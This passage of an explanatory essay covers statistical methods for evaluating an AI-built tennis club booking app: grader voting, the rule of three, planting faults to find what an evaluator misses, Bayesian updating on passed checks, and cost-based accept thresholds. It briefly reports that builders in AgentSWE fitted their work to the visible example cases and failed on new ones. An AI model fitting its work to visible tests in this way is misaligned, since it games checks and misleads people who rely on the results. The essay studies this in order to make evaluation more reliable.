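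3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With a majority vote of three, the chance of rejecting a perfect product over 32 plans falls to about 1%. The vote also reduces false passes. If a grader misses a real fault 20% of the time, the majority misses it about 10% of the time.

Voting doesn't correct mistakes that repeat, as they would for a browser agent that can't drag a booking across the timetable. A person can catch these mistakes by checking each failure, which takes little work because a perfect product gets only about one false failure per 100 plans.

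Zhong and colleagues report that their automatic evaluator agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 steps. If disagreements were independent, a product with 32 plans of ten steps each would still have a 96% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99^320). Some disagreements would be wrong passes or mistakes by the experts, so the evaluator would reject fewer than 96% of good products. Catasta reports validating ViBench 2.0's grading protocol specifically to keep the strict score reliable.

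### What thirty clean trials can rule out

Even with a perfect grader, the evaluator sees only a sample of what the app will do. Suppose each booking fails with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent bookings all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 30 bookings all succeed, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 10%. That's a weak guarantee, because a club that takes 200 bookings a week could still have as many as 20 failures a week. To bring the limit down to 1%, she would need 300 bookings in a row without a failure.

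The rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. Thirty bookings of court three from one test account are closer to one trial repeated thirty times. She could draw the member, court, day and hour at random for each booking, or copy last month's bookings from the club's records. When Nukrai and colleagues checked their browser evaluator by hand, they chose about 200 test runs at random from every type of test. Finding no grading errors in a sample of that size would put the error rate below about 1.5%.

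Random trials are bad at finding rare faults. If two members request the same court at the same moment once in every 5,000 bookings, 300 random bookings have only about a 6% chance of including such a collision. The evaluator found the double booking because she set out to cause one. She needs both kinds of test, since her targeted tests don't measure how often ordinary bookings fail.

### Planting faults to find out what the evaluator misses

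The evaluator may also overlook faults that occur in front of her. To measure how often, she can ask a colleague to plant faults in a copy of the app without telling her where they are. *WebTestPilot* (2026) measures automated testers this way, by injecting bugs into four working web applications.

Suppose the colleague plants ten faults and the evaluator finds eight. Her estimated detection rate is 80%. If she also found 12 real faults in the original app, the estimated total is 12 / 0.8 = 15, so about three real faults remain.

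This estimate is very rough. She found eight of the ten planted faults, so her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%, which would leave between one and twelve real faults undiscovered. The estimate also assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. People tend to plant simple mistakes such as a wrong price, which are easier to notice than two features that interfere with each other, so the real number is more likely above three than below it.

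The choice of faults matters more than their number. The colleague should delete a few features as well as break others, since a missing feature is easy to overlook. If the evaluator doesn't notice that members can no longer cancel a booking, she has probably stopped working from her list of criteria.

Deliberately planting faults in the software can also show that one kind of evidence is nearly worthless. Suppose a reviewer plants eight display faults and two payment faults, and her checks find all the display faults but neither payment fault. She should stop trusting her payment checks, even though finding eight out of ten faults sounds good.

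### How much a passed check should change her mind

A passed check is strong evidence only if unfinished products usually fail it. Bayes' rule shows how strong. Let F mean that the product is finished:

P(F | pass) = P(pass | F) × P(F) / [P(pass | F) × P(F) + P(pass | not F) × P(not F)]

The prior, P(F), is the probability, before anyone runs the check, that the product is finished. Suppose 90% of finished products and 20% of unfinished ones pass the check. If the prior is 50%, a pass raises the probability that the product is finished to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. If the prior is 8%, a pass raises it to 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.184), or about 28%.

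| Prior | After one pass | After one failure | After two independent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 28% | 1% | 64% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% | 95% |
| 65% | 89% | 19% | 97% |

The first prior is roughly the completion rate of the best models in SWE-CoWork, and the last is the best rate in ViBench 2.0. Neither is obviously right for the club. Its app is a web product like those in ViBench 2.0, and probably smaller, but the club's request is a single sentence. The evaluator can try several priors, and if her verdict changes between them, she needs more evidence.

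She can estimate the other two numbers from apps whose condition she already knows. The copies with planted faults show how often broken apps pass, and an app the club already uses without trouble can show how often good apps pass.

Some checks barely change the probability that a project is finished. If 90% of finished products and 80% of unfinished ones pass the builder's own tests, a pass raises a prior of 50% to only 53%. The example cases in AgentSWE were a weak check of this kind. Wang and colleagues found that builders fitted their work to the visible cases and rarely delivered an agent that met the requirement on new ones.

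The last column of the table assumes that the checks are independent. Running the same workflow twice doesn't count as two checks, and neither does running two workflows that both take the confirmation message as proof of a booking. A workflow and a search of the database are closer to independent, because a fault that goes undetected by one will often show up in the other.

This arithmetic can't offset a confirmed failure. Once the evaluator has produced a double booking by hand, twenty passes on other criteria don't make it any less likely that the app double-books courts.

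### Three possible verdicts

A middle verdict, for products the client can use despite known faults, is more useful than a simple yes or no. With only those two options, the evaluator would have to treat a missing confirmation message as seriously as a missing payment.

| Verdict | When to give it | What the manager receives |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Every required criterion passes, and the evidence is strong enough for the stakes | The app, with a list of anything the evaluator didn't test |
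| Accept with listed gaps | Every critical criterion passes, and the manager agrees to live with each remaining fault | The app, the list of faults, and a date or workaround for each |
| Return | A critical criterion fails, or nobody could test it | The failed criteria and the steps that reproduce each failure |

A criterion that nobody could test shouldn't count as passed. If the payment company's test mode is down all week, the evaluator has no new evidence about criterion 8.

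How confident she has to be before accepting depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *L* be the cost of accepting an app that turns out not to work, *D* the cost of sending back one that does, and *p* the probability that it works. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and returning it has an expected cost of p × D. Accepting is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > L / (L + D)

Suppose a week's delay costs the club £100 of the manager's time, while a bad app would cost £900 in refunds and lost fees. The threshold for accepting the app is then 90%. Starting from a prior of 50%, one pass on the check above isn't enough, but two independent passes are. If the club needs the app only for a weekend tournament and has a paper timetable as a backup, a bad app might cost £100. The threshold then falls to 50%, and one pass is enough. These amounts are invented, and a real manager would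 struggle to estimate them, but even a rough ratio between the two costs shows whether another day of testing is worthwhile.

The club can also reduce the harm from a mistake. Ten members could use the app for two weeks while the manager keeps the old timetable and compares the payment page with the bank statement. This lowers *L* and gives the evaluator a sample of real bookings for the rule of three.

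### The verdict on the tennis club's app

The first version goes back to the builder even though it passes 14 of 16 criteria, because the club can't do without the two it fails. It allows double booking, so two families may turn up for the same court, and it shows a faked payment status, so the manager may stop chasing members who owe money.

A slightly higher score wouldn't change this. Splitting one of the passed criteria into seven would raise the score to 20 of 22, or 91%, without changing the app the club gets. That is above the 90% that Vibe Code Bench used to require for a workflow.

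Another app could pass 14 of 16 criteria and get a different verdict. Suppose it fails criterion 11 because it shows no confirmation after a booking, and criterion 13 because it lets members book an hour that has already passed. Members can still find their bookings in the timetable, and booking a past hour doesn't stop anyone else from using a court. If the manager agrees, the club can start using this app on Monday with both faults recorded.

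The verdict on the first app also depends on how the club will use it. For the weekend tournament, one organiser might enter all the bookings and take cash at the desk. Requests would then never collide, and nobody would open the payment page. The evaluator could accept the app for that weekend with both faults listed, as long as the club doesn't use it for ordinary bookings afterwards.

After the builder repairs the app, she checks all 16 criteria again and runs new hidden tests for the two that failed. Repairing the double booking means changing the code that saves bookings, which could easily break cancelling. *ProductWebBench* (2026) uses a similar rule for websites that change in stages. After each change, the grader repeats every check that passed earlier, and the checks themselves stay fixed.

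The second version passes all 16 criteria and the new tests. The evaluator hasn't tested what happens to bookings when the clocks go back in October. Any problem there would affect one night a year, when nobody is playing, and the manager can check the next morning's timetable by hand. The evaluator accepts the app and lists the clock change as untested.
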